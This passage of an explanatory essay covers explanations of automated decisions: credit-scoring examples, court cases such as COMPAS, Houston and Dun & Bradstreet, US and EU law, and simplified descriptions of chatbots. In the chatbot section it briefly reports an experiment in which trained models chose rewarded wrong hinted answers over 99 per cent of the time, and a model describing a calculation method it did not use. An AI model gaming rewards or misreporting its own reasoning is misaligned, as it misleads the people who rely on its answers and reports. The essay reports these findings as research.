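| Would repay, but refused | 40 | 160 |
| Would not repay, but approved | 160 | 40 |
| All mistakes | 200 | 200 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |

The accuracy is identical, but a creditworthy person in group B is four times as likely to be refused. This pattern justifies asking the lender why, though it doesn't prove that the lender is biased or careless. The lender can't reply that its network is too complex, because the question is about results. Under the proposal, a lender with no good answer would have to reveal more about its data and design, perhaps to an auditor first.

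A model with few false positives and few false negatives would attract little further scrutiny. One that often makes both kinds of error would almost always have to be opened to inspection, since it has little good performance to protect. Some imbalance between the two is reasonable, because most people would rather give food aid to a few families who don't need it than refuse families who do. A benefits agency could therefore defend a model that errs toward giving aid.

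In practice, the lender doesn't know the figures in the first row, because it sees which approved borrowers default but not whether refused applicants would have repaid. The proposal offers three answers to this problem. The lender can estimate the figures and publish its method. It can also count refusals by group, which doesn't require knowing who would have repaid. The third answer is that if a lender can't produce any estimate for such an important decision, that is itself informative to the public. This last answer is a bit hasty, since the missing information limits careful lenders too. A careful lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and see whether they repay, at some cost.

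### Trade secrets and gaming

Besides citing complexity, operators often justify their silence by saying that disclosure would let competitors copy a model without paying to develop it. Published error rates give a competitor nothing to copy, so this objection applies only to more detailed disclosure. It is also weak when a public agency has paid for the development, because the developer has already recovered its costs.

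Trade secrecy is normally limited because rivals may buy a product, take it apart and work out how it was made. They can't do that with a scoring system whose results are scattered among thousands of applicants. Buyers often can't judge the system's quality either, so secrecy may protect a bad product as well as a clever one. Where the secret is valuable, an operator can show it to an auditor or a court under a duty of confidentiality. The EU's top court also took this approach in its 2025 Dun & Bradstreet judgment.

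The other objection is that applicants who know the rules may game them, changing their behaviour to get a better score without becoming better borrowers. This is possible only if the feature is an imperfect sign of what the lender cares about, and applicants can change it with little effort or expense while their real creditworthiness stays the same. Rounding an income up to 45,000 euros to escape the original formula's penalty meets these conditions, but only if the lender doesn't check the figure, for example by asking for a payslip. Applicants can't easily add ten years at an address, and somebody who starts paying bills on time to protect their score has become a better risk.

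The objection that people would game a disclosed model is sometimes sound. If police identify gang members by watching their meeting place, publishing the address would quickly make the method useless. Fraud detection is similar. The scholars concede that a secret model may occasionally be the best available, but they want the operator to explain why, at least to an oversight body.

Reasoning about operators' motives can become circular, because people who assume that operators have selfish reasons for secrecy will see every refusal to explain as proof. Published errors reduce this risk by giving outsiders evidence besides the refusal.

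### Three American cases

Eric Loomis was sentenced in Wisconsin after the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, the commercial tool for predicting reoffending, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), the developer refused to disclose the algorithm, which it called a trade secret, and said it had not designed COMPAS for sentencing. Loomis argued that nobody could challenge the scientific validity of a secret formula. According to the Public Defender's *Court of Appeals certifies issues challenging use of COMPAS assessments at sentencing* (2015), an appeal court thought the question important enough to pass straight to the state's highest court.

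In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), all seven justices of the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against Loomis, holding that judges may consider COMPAS scores if they observe certain cautions. The vendor, equivant, stresses in its own account, *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, that other factors supported the sentence and so COMPAS had not determined it. This defence is awkward because the judge didn't need the score if it made no difference, and Loomis had reason to check it if it made any. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

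The COMPAS formula is probably simple, so complexity did very little to prevent an explanation. The main obstacle was secrecy, and another was the state's ignorance. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* reports that the court noted Wisconsin had not tested and calibrated COMPAS for its own population. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained separately that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. In Kroll's terms, Wisconsin had decided that the tool was fit for use without the local evidence to justify that decision.

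The Houston school district rated its teachers with software from the company SAS, which estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test scores. The district could dismiss teachers with low ratings. SAS kept its method secret even from the district, which admitted that it didn't check the ratings or pay anybody else to. The teachers' union sued. Its expert had much more access to the code than any teacher would get, but still couldn't reproduce the scores.

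In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), federal judge Stephen Smith let the union's main claim go to trial because teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. He reasoned that if a public body makes important decisions with a secret algorithm and this denies people a fair process, the remedy is to end the policy and let the algorithm stay secret, so he didn't order SAS to reveal anything. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers couldn't verify.

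The main obstacles were again secrecy and the operator's choice not to know how the software worked. But complexity also played a part in Houston. The software calculated the ratings jointly, so correcting one teacher's data could change every other teacher's score, and the district would not rerun the whole analysis to fix one mistake. Even with the full code, a teacher would have needed a statistician and the data for the whole district.

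In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care it would pay for. Nurses had previously used their own judgement. Now they filled in a questionnaire, and the software used about 60 of the answers to sort each person into a category with a fixed number of hours. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32, and that the nurse who assessed her couldn't say why.

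Legal Aid of Arkansas sued, and the errors came out during the litigation. The software company had installed a version that left out diabetes, and the program handled cerebral palsy wrongly, which affected hundreds of people. In May 2018 a state judge stopped Arkansas from using the system because the state had not given the public proper notice of it. Sorting people by 60 answers is simple by the standards of machine learning. A competent programmer with the rules and the code could have found both errors before the first assessment. The obstacle was that the people running the system didn't understand it and hadn't checked it. Nothing suggests they knew about the errors and hid them.

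None of these three systems was a large neural network, perhaps partly because all three date from before such models became common in government. The cases are also a skewed sample, since people rarely sue over a decision that an agency has explained well. But they show that the people affected by a simple model can find it as hard to understand as a complicated one.

### Developers who don't understand their models

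Developers of large language models themselves say that they do not understand how the models work. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". He added that outsiders are right to find this alarming, since no earlier technology had been so poorly understood by its makers. He also called for much more research on the problem and for rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices.

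In a 2016 post for the London School of Economics, the law professor Frank Pasquale compared descriptions of machine learning as "infinitely complex" to a kind of mysticism that helps companies avoid regulation. He argued that however complex a credit score is, a person may still want to know whether health records went into it, and anyone can read a list of data sources. Governments can also forbid unfair results, he wrote, or withhold licences from banks that can't explain loan decisions to customers.

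Pasquale gives the example of Affirm, a lending company. When asked why the company had made a particular loan, its chief executive said, "I wouldn't know", and referred to its mathematical model. But its lawyer said the firm wanted to avoid a tool that seemed neutral but had an unequal impact. So the company could say it didn't know why it had lent to one borrower while still taking an interest in the pattern across all of them, and it could have told the public about that pattern.

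In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors made a related complaint about an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They objected to talk of powerful digital minds, said builders are responsible for what they build, and wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs.

Both criticisms came before Amodei's essay and fit it imperfectly. Amodei's claim is about mechanism, and it is broadly true. Independent researchers who have every parameter of an open model can't explain most of what it does either. The essay also asked for some regulation, so it seems unlikely that it was meant to deflect it. Still, people can easily repeat "we do not understand our own creations" without saying that it refers to mechanism, and then it seems to cover things the developer knows well.

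### Facts that companies could simply state

Wan and colleagues' index is a good way to see what those things are. It scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, and few of the answers require any understanding of a model's inner workings. The latest edition came out in December 2025 and covers the companies' main models as of that May, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. These are some of the results:

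| What the company discloses | Companies, out of 13 |
| --- | --- |
| Whose computers it used for training | 9 |
| How much training data it used | 5 |
| How much computation the final training run took | 2 |
| What the model cost to build | 2 |
| Its main sources of licensed data | 1 |
| How far its test questions overlap with its training data | 0 |

Measuring the overlap in the last row takes work, but the information in the other rows is in a company's records. Six companies (Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) earned no points for information about the model itself, including its size and basic design.

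Anthropic scored on three of the 34 questions about how it had built its model, and got no points for the properties of its training data or its use of computing power. Amodei's essay can't account for that, because Anthropic doesn't need to understand Claude's reasoning to state how much text it trained on. The company did much better elsewhere. Wan and colleagues call it a leader in publishing data on how people use its model, and it was one of only three companies to report how well its safety measures worked.

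IBM scored 95 out of 100 and got all 34 of the points that Anthropic mostly missed. It published a budget of about 10 million dollars for its Granite 3 model, including 4 million for processing data. So nothing inherent to language models prevents a developer from answering these questions. IBM may have had less to lose, though, because its model was small and its customers are businesses, which tend to demand documentation. A company that spends hundreds of times as much on a frontier model gives away more when it describes how it built the model.

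Wan and colleagues suggest some likely motives. Companies that face copyright lawsuits have a reason not to list their data, and Anthropic paid 1.5 billion dollars to settle one such case. Companies may also regard their computing resources as a competitive advantage. The developers whose models probably used the most computation were the least open about it. Publishing test results, by contrast, is good marketing. Ten other companies the researchers approached were left out of the index, and some explained why they declined. One said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, another that this transparency didn't suit a company with business customers, and a third that its team was too busy. The researchers don't list complexity among the reasons.

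The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, partly because the questions became harder. The researchers replaced or rewrote most of them, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, says that they deliberately raised the standard. Fewer companies also filled in their own reports. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computation and energy it had used for training, and in 2025 it didn't. More complex models wouldn't have prevented it from reporting those figures.

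The index measures what companies disclose, not whether anyone understands or benefits from it. A company could score well without helping a refused loan applicant understand the decision. The index is most useful here as a list of questions that companies could not truthfully call too complex to answer.

### Telling an excuse from a limit

The first thing to check is how much the claim of complexity covers. "We can't trace how the network combined these 4,000 inputs" is specific and may well be true. But "The system is too complex to explain" is an excuse, whatever the system is, when it answers a question about error rates or data sources.

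Other people's attempts to explain a model can also show whether complexity is the obstacle. If outside researchers with full access get stuck in the same place as the developer, the limit is real, as it is for most of the mechanism of a large language model. If a competitor publishes the same information about a similar product, complexity probably isn't what prevents disclosure. An operator that refuses access even to an auditor bound by confidentiality makes its claim impossible to check. That should count against it, although it might have another reason for refusing, such as a contract with a supplier.

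An operator's behaviour is also evidence of whether it is using complexity as an excuse. A lender has some credibility when it says that it needs the network if it built a readable model, found it clearly worse and published the comparison. Without trying, it can't know that complexity was necessary. Spending money on reducing the problem and publishing failures also suggest that an operator is sincere. Anthropic's researchers admitted that their graphs fell short on most prompts, which a company that only wanted an excuse would not publish.

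An organisation may be using complexity as an excuse if it makes confident claims about its model when selling it, but says it can't explain the model when somebody complains. A supplier that advertises a model as accurate and fair must have measured something, so people can ask what it measured, on whom, and with what result.

These signs help to judge a claim, but they seldom reveal the motive behind it. A lender that calls its network too complex may be hiding discrimination, saving the cost of an analyst, or repeating in good faith what its supplier said, and the refusal letter reads the same in each case. Internal emails might show the motive, but outsiders rarely see them without a lawsuit. For the people affected, the motive often matters less than whether they can check the result. Judge Smith's reasoning in Houston rested on the fact that a teacher could lose a job over a number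 that neither the teacher nor the district could verify, and it didn't depend on anyone having acted in bad faith.

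## Does the law accept complexity as a reason not to explain?

In the EU and the United States, the law mostly doesn't accept complexity as an excuse for not explaining credit decisions. The clearest ruling is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a dispute that began with a phone contract for 10 euros a month.

### The refused phone contract

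A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a contract to a customer, called CK in the judgment, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) rated her as not creditworthy enough. CK went to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles people to such information when an automated process alone makes a decision that significantly affects them.

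D&B challenged the order in court, claiming that trade secrecy protected it from telling CK more than it already had. It had given her a score and a statement that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against D&B. The ruling became final, but D&B disclosed nothing further. The City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough, so CK had to sue again to get it enforced.

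The Vienna court that heard this second case asked an expert what D&B should disclose. The expert's minimum was

- the personal data D&B had used, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value CK had received for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted D&B to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after it scored CK, so that CK could check the explanation against other cases.

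There was good reason to check D&B's explanation, because the information it had given CK showed very good credit standing, while the refusal was based on a profile in which she counted as unable to pay 10 euros a month. If the Vienna court read the evidence correctly, D&B had explained a result that was not used in the refusal.

### What the EU's top court decided

The Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice, which held that the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. A company must explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. The person must be able to tell which of their data the company used, because otherwise they can't exercise their GDPR right to contest the decision.

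The court held that complexity doesn't release a company from this duty, and that a company can't meet the duty just by sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. If the lender in the earlier examples sent a refused applicant its formula as a line of program code, it would probably fail this test, but the worked table of points would probably pass. A lender with a neural network would fail whether it published all the parameters or replied that nobody can follow them.

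The court suggested that it might be enough, for example, to tell CK the extent to which different data would have changed the result. A company can give this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual, even for a network that nobody understands. The court left it to the Vienna judges to decide whether a counterfactual would be enough for CK. D&B would also have to explain the contradiction between the good score it had reported and the bad profile behind the refusal.

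If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person asking may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The EU Court of Justice held that the GDPR doesn't allow this, because an authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

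CK did not get everything on the expert's list, though. Katja Langenbucher and Kevin Bauer, professors at Goethe University Frankfurt, read the judgment as denying access to the formula, and they doubt that this helps consumers. In *Explaining Credit Scores*, they argue that a formula that means nothing to CK could be very useful to a specialist, who could simplify it for her, audit it or help her sue. The judgment's wording is a little more open than their reading, since the court held only that a formula on its own isn't a sufficient explanation. But the judgment gives little support to a person who wants the formula.

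### What national courts have done since

Within two weeks, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the credit agencies' trade body about the judgment. In August 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against an agency that had denied making any automated decisions, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*.

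A German court has since set out in some detail what an explanation must contain. In July 2018 a woman applied to TeamBank for a loan of 5,000 euros. SCHUFA gave her a score of 85.96 per cent, which the bank classed as "significantly increased to high risk", and she was refused the loan. SCHUFA had no record of missed payments. When she asked it for an explanation, it sent general information about the types of data it uses, and Hesse's data protection commissioner considered that sufficient.

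The Administrative Court of Wiesbaden disagreed in November 2025. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that SCHUFA must tell her which data it used, why they help to predict repayment, and whether her neighbourhood affected the result. It must also rank the factors by influence, describe how changes in them would alter the score, and explain why 85.96 per cent counts as a high risk, but it may keep its formulas and comparison groups secret. By then SCHUFA had announced its new score with twelve public criteria, and the judges saw no plausible reason for so much secrecy about the old one. According to IHK Saarland, a chamber of commerce that summarised the court's press release, the commissioner must now act against SCHUFA but can choose how.

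Regulators can also punish companies that don't explain. In September 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company 492,000 euros for giving boilerplate answers to questions about automated credit card refusals, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's €492,000 Fine* (2025) adds that the applicants had demonstrated good creditworthiness.

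### Proving that there was a decision

All these rights depend on an automated decision, and a credit agency can argue that it only calculates a score while the bank decides. The Court of Justice limited this argument in December 2023, in an earlier stage of the Wiesbaden case. It held that calculating a score is itself a decision if the bank relies heavily on the score, but left national courts to establish whether a bank had done so.

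German courts disagree about how much evidence it takes to show that a SCHUFA score determined a decision. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes 2025 rulings in which regional courts in Bamberg and Bayreuth inferred the score's influence partly from the fact that banks pay for it. The courts awarded the claimants 1,000 and 3,000 euros in damages, and SCHUFA announced appeals. Higher courts in Nuremberg and Munich have required specific evidence about the individual decision and have dismissed claims that lacked it.

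Courts also disagree about secrecy. According to the summary in Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's online collection of laws and rulings, the Bayreuth court held that the agency must explain which data affected the score, how, and with what weight, and that it could not refuse by citing trade secrecy. In another case in the same collection, the court found that there was no automated decision and accepted trade secrecy as an additional reason to withhold the algorithm.

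In June 2026 Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), ruled similarly to the German appeal courts. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in April 2019. Such companies use these scores to decide whether customers may pay by invoice or in instalments, and may refuse them automatically. A lower court thought this entitled the man to an explanation. The credit agency objected that his right couldn't depend on whether it had "somehow, somewhere, at some time perhaps" contributed to a decision about him, and the Verwaltungsgerichtshof agreed that a mere possibility isn't enough. It overturned the ruling because the lower court hadn't established that the company had made any particular decision about the man, or how such a decision had affected him.

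The Austrian court's reading fits the law's wording, which gives a right to an explanation of a decision. But it puts the burden of proof on the person who knows least. A customer who sees only that a shop doesn't offer payment by invoice may not suspect that a score was involved, and the evidence is in the shop's records. According to vzbv, some people reported that SCHUFA's new score rated them lower although neither their finances nor their payment behaviour had changed. Under the court's reading, they would have a right to an explanation only if the score had then led to a decision against them.

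### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American federal law has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants to the specific reasons whether a person or a program refused them, so they don't have to argue about what counts as an automated decision. Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules, requires the lender to give its principal reasons. Telling applicants only that they didn't reach the required score is not enough.

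In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, concluded that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing applicants even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. A lender couldn't use its lack of understanding of its own technology as an excuse. If it couldn't identify its reasons, it couldn't lawfully use that algorithm to refuse people.

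The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. This removed the agency's interpretation of the law but did not change the law, and neither the Act nor Regulation B contains an exception for complexity. A court could still reach the circular's conclusion. But lenders have lost a clear warning, and may reasonably expect the agency to be less interested in enforcing the point.

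In April 2026 the CFPB changed Regulation B, with effect from 21 July. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* is strongly critical of the changes but confirms that they leave the rules on refusal notices untouched. The most important change for automated lending concerns discrimination. Previously, a lender could break the rules with a practice that looked neutral but harmed one group more than others without a good business reason. The CFPB now interprets the Act as prohibiting only intentional discrimination, including the use of neutral-looking criteria as a deliberate proxy for something like race. A fair housing group has asked a federal court to overturn the new rule.

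In the earlier invented example, creditworthy people in group B were four times as likely to be refused as those in group A. Under the new rule, that pattern alone would not violate Regulation B. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, borrowers could still challenge it under some state laws and, for mortgages, the Fair Housing Act. But the refusal letters are unlikely to alert them to the pattern, because each person refused in group B could receive a letter with correct reasons and never learn about the other 159.

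### Two lawful letters about the same refusal

The official commentary on Regulation B leaves lenders some freedom in choosing which reasons to give. It describes two acceptable methods, which compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for either applicants who only just passed or all applicants. Lenders may also use other methods that give similar results.

The choice can change the letter. The applicant who scored 28 with the lender's formula might compare with the two groups like this (the averages are invented):

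| Part of the formula | Refused applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | +20 | +25 | 5 | +30 | 10 |
| Missed payments | −10 | −2 | 8 | −6 | 4 |
| Years at the address | +6 | +7 | 1 | +10 | 4 |
| Low income with a missed payment | −8 | 0 | 8 | −2 | 6 |
| Score, with the starting 20 | 28 | 50 | 22 | 52 | 24 |

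The main reasons are the missed payment and the joint penalty under the first method, but income under the second. Both letters would be accurate, but one would lead the applicant to clear up their payment record and the other to look for a better-paid job. The Wiesbaden court's requirement to rank the factors raises the same difficulty, because a ranking also depends on whom the agency compares the person with.

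The commentary doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" is a sufficient reason. The lender also doesn't have to say what would have led to approval, even though removing the missed payment alone wouldn't have been enough.

Even so, the commentary requires the reasons to be factors that the system actually scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal reason, even if it would look strange to the applicant. A letter that listed job changes as a reason would be unlawful, since the lender's formula doesn't consider them. But the two methods assume a scorecard that adds up points for each factor. A neural network has no such points, so the lender has to estimate each factor's influence first, perhaps with Shapley values. An error in that estimate would carry over into the letter, and the applicant couldn't detect it.

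### Article 86 of the EU's AI Act

The GDPR's right covers fully automated decisions, so a lender can try to avoid it by having a loan officer approve each refusal. The right in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers such cases too. It lets a person ask an organisation that used a high-risk AI system in a decision about them for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way, and they must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

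The Act lists the high-risk uses in an annex, including employment, education, law enforcement, migration and access to essential services, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Evaluating people's creditworthiness is also high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes. Article 86 excludes one listed category, critical infrastructure, and allows other laws to make further exceptions. It also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR should normally still govern fully automated refusals.

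The applicant may not learn much from an Article 86 explanation. A lender could write that the loan officer considered a credit score and two payslips, and that the score was too low. That describes the system's role and perhaps the main elements of the decision, but it doesn't explain why the score was low. Courts may demand more, as they did under the GDPR, whose wording is no more specific.

Nobody has been able to test this yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the start date as 2 August 2026, and that date formally stands because the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* doesn't postpone Article 86. But the amendments do postpone the rules that classify these systems as high-risk, to 2 December 2027. In slides that appear in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the European Commission explained that no system counts as high-risk until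 those rules apply, so Article 86 has no practical effect before then. The slides concerned the proposed amendments, but the final version has the same structure. A refused applicant therefore formally has the right but can't use it for about another year.

Lawmakers said in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that they delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, and because keeping the original date would have made compliance much more expensive. The regulation also confirms a grace period for systems already on the market when the rules take effect, provided their design doesn't change significantly. Under the AI Act, this grace period covers organisations that use a system as well as those that supply it. A private lender that keeps an old model unchanged could therefore argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86 even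 after December 2027.

### Who checks the explanation?

The Court of Justice requires companies to explain the procedure they "actually applied", which amounts to requiring faithful explanations. Langenbucher and Bauer doubt that anyone outside a company can enforce this. Only the company can run its model to produce counterfactuals, and it can choose the ones that make it look best.

Suppose the lender's neural network gives lower scores to people from certain postal codes. The lender refuses an applicant from one of these areas and writes that an income of 68,000 euros would have led to approval. This may be true, but the applicant might also have got the loan on their existing income if they had lived two streets away. The lender would still have to say that it used the postal code, because people must be able to understand which of their data went into the decision. If other courts follow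 Wiesbaden and require a ranking, the lender would also have to reveal how much the postal code mattered, though the applicant would have to trust that ranking too.

Langenbucher and Bauer propose that a neutral body, probably a public one, should have access to the model and produce standardised explanations for anyone who asks. This would address the company's conflict of interest better than giving the company a more detailed duty to explain. Data protection authorities can already demand any information they need for their work, so they could at least check a sample of explanations by rerunning the models, though they would need staff who can do this.

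CK discovered that something was wrong because the explanation contradicted the refusal, but most false explanations would be consistent with the refusal. Even with that evidence, CK waited more than five years after the first court ruling for the Court of Justice to define her right, and the woman in Wiesbaden waited seven years to learn that SCHUFA owed her a better answer. Few people would go through that just for a phone contract or a small loan. The rules probably do more good through their effect on companies, which now know that a court may reject both silence and boilerplate. SCHUFA announced its simpler score two months after the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, but it had been fighting lawsuits for years and may have decided on the change earlier.

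### Chatbots

Most conversations with a chatbot give the user none of these rights, because no organisation is making a decision about them, such as refusing them credit. Someone who asks about a rash and gets bad advice decides for themselves what to do with it. The AI Act has had transparency rules for AI that interacts directly with people since August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. These rules are meant to ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine, but they don't entitle anyone to learn why it gave a particular answer.

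The rights can apply to the same language model if an organisation uses it differently. An employer in the EU that lets a chatbot reject job applicants without human review owes them an explanation under the GDPR, even though the model's developer can't trace most of its outputs. The employer could work one out with repeated counterfactual tests, but only if it had kept the application, the exact instructions it gave the chatbot and access to the same version of the model.

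## What goes wrong when a model is explained simply to the public?

EU law requires explanations to be concise and intelligible, so the lender has to leave things out, and a short letter can mislead even if every word is true. Suppose the lender tells the applicant who scored 28, "We refused your application mainly because of a missed payment." This is true, because the missed payment has the largest Shapley value. But most people would take it to mean that the lender would have approved the loan without the missed payment, when the applicant would still have been four points short.

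The word "mainly" causes the trouble. To an engineer, it describes a share of the gap between two applicants' scores. Babic and Cohen point out that refused borrowers want to know what to change before applying again, so the applicant reads "mainly" as advice.

The sentence can also make an honest lender look dishonest. Somebody with one missed payment, an income of 60,000 euros and five years at their address scores exactly 50 and gets a loan. If that person is the applicant's neighbour, the applicant may well conclude that their own missed payment was a pretext.

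A better letter would be only a little longer:

> You scored 28 points and needed 50. You lost 18 points for your missed payment: 10 for the missed payment itself, and 8 because your income is also under 45,000 euros. Without it you would have scored 46, and we would still have refused you. If you had not missed the payment, an income of 48,000 euros or five years at your address would have been enough. If you think our record of the missed payment is wrong, please tell us.

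This letter corrects the false impression and gives the applicant something to check, but it still omits a lot. It mentions two routes to approval and leaves out two others, an income of 68,000 euros or 14 years at the address, because the lender judged them impractical. It also doesn't explain how long a missed payment stays on record. In two years, the applicant will reach five years at their address just by staying there. They will then score 50 if the missed payment is off their record and 32 if it isn't. The lender may also have changed its formula by then, and other lenders may use different ones.

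The letter doesn't help anyone judge the score itself, because it omits the reason for counting years at an address and the number of people with 28 points who would have repaid.

### "It just predicts the next word"

The most common short explanation of a chatbot is that it just predicts the next word. This is a fair description of how the output appears, one token at a time. It also describes the first stage of training, in which the model tries to predict the next token of existing texts and training reduces

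loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

If the text continues with "loan", which the model gave a probability of 0.705, the loss is 0.35. If it continues with "weather", which had a probability of 0.035, the loss is 3.35 and the parameters change more.

Someone who knows only this much will correctly expect that a chatbot can write fluently about something it has no facts on, that its answer can depend on how the question is worded, and that two people who ask the same thing may get different replies.

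The description leaves out the training that comes afterwards. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, lists the training methods of 12 open reasoning models, and all 12 went through reinforcement learning. In this stage the model writes whole answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. DeepSeek's R1 learned partly through a version called group relative policy optimisation, in which the model answers the same question several times and training compares the answers:

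advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 2 of 8 answers to a maths problem are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct answer an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct answers and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones. "Predict" is a poor word for what the model does afterwards, because there is no existing text for its next word to match, and its probabilities now partly reflect which answers were rewarded.

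An experiment by Anthropic shows how much training can change a model's answers. The researchers gave models quiz questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers, and rewarded the models for choosing those answers. By the end of training, the models chose them in over 99 per cent of cases, although they still wrote one token at a time.

Saying that a model predicts the next word also leaves out any computation that looks further ahead. In the carrot and rabbit experiment, changing an activation before a line began altered the line's rhyme. This suggests that "next word" describes the model's output at each step better than its internal computation.

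People who take the phrase "predicts the next word" too literally may conclude that a chatbot can only repeat what it has read. Claude 3.5 Haiku's method for adding 36 and 59 is evidence against that, since the same parts work for every pair of two-digit numbers. People may also assume that a program with such a simple task must be simple, although predicting the last line of a worked calculation can require doing the calculation. Or they may think a word predictor can't do much damage, but a chatbot connected to a company's email can send messages, because the command to send one is also a series of tokens.

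The phrase explains almost nothing about any particular answer. For example, it can't explain why a version of Claude replied to an English message in Russian, because it would have been just as true if the reply had been in English.

### "It thinks like a person"

The opposite simplification has become more tempting since chatbots began to write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, suspect that people see familiar problem-solving phrases in it and infer that the answer must be right, but their study didn't test this explanation.

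It is easy to make a machine sound as if it thinks like a person. MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) describes how Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl did this with a network that played the video game *Frogger*. They recorded people talking aloud as they played, then trained a second network to translate the first one's moves into similar remarks, such as "I'm moving left to stay behind the blue truck". The remark might give the real reason for the move, but the second network would have sounded just as natural if the first had moved left for another reason.

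Riedl also recalled watching the Go champion Lee Sedol play against DeepMind's AlphaGo while commentators talked about what the program was seeing and thinking. He said AlphaGo didn't work that way, but the commentary seemed essential for following the match. This is the best case for the simplification, because a spectator needs to know which stones are in danger, and a slightly false story about what the program is thinking can convey that.

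Users who rely on a chatbot's answers need to know when those answers will be wrong, and comparing the chatbot to a person misleads them about this. People often hesitate when they are unsure, but a chatbot may state an invented fact in the same tone as a true one. It may also fail at easy tasks after doing a similar but harder one, which people usually don't. And while people can normally describe how they just added two numbers, Haiku described carrying the 1, a method it hadn't used.

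Both simplifications also make it easy to forget that people at the company chose which answers earned a reward. If the program only predicts words, nobody seems to have decided how it should answer, and if it thinks for itself, the program seems to have decided on its own.

A short description might go like this:

> A chatbot writes its answer a piece of a word at a time. It learned by imitating a huge amount of human writing, then by practising on tasks where some answers scored higher than others. Its calculations can take account of words it hasn't written yet. It can be wrong without sounding unsure, including about how it reached its answer.

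This still leaves out who set the scores and what they rewarded, which a citizen would most need to know to judge the company. It also leaves out the instructions the company adds to every conversation and any searches the program runs before it replies.

### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

The better letter is based on the assumption that more of the truth helps. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) gives reason to doubt this. In the study, people estimated the prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side with help from a model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat and the same estimate from the model. Only some people also saw the model's formula, which added 350,000 dollars per bathroom and 1,000 dollars per square foot, and in one version used six further features.

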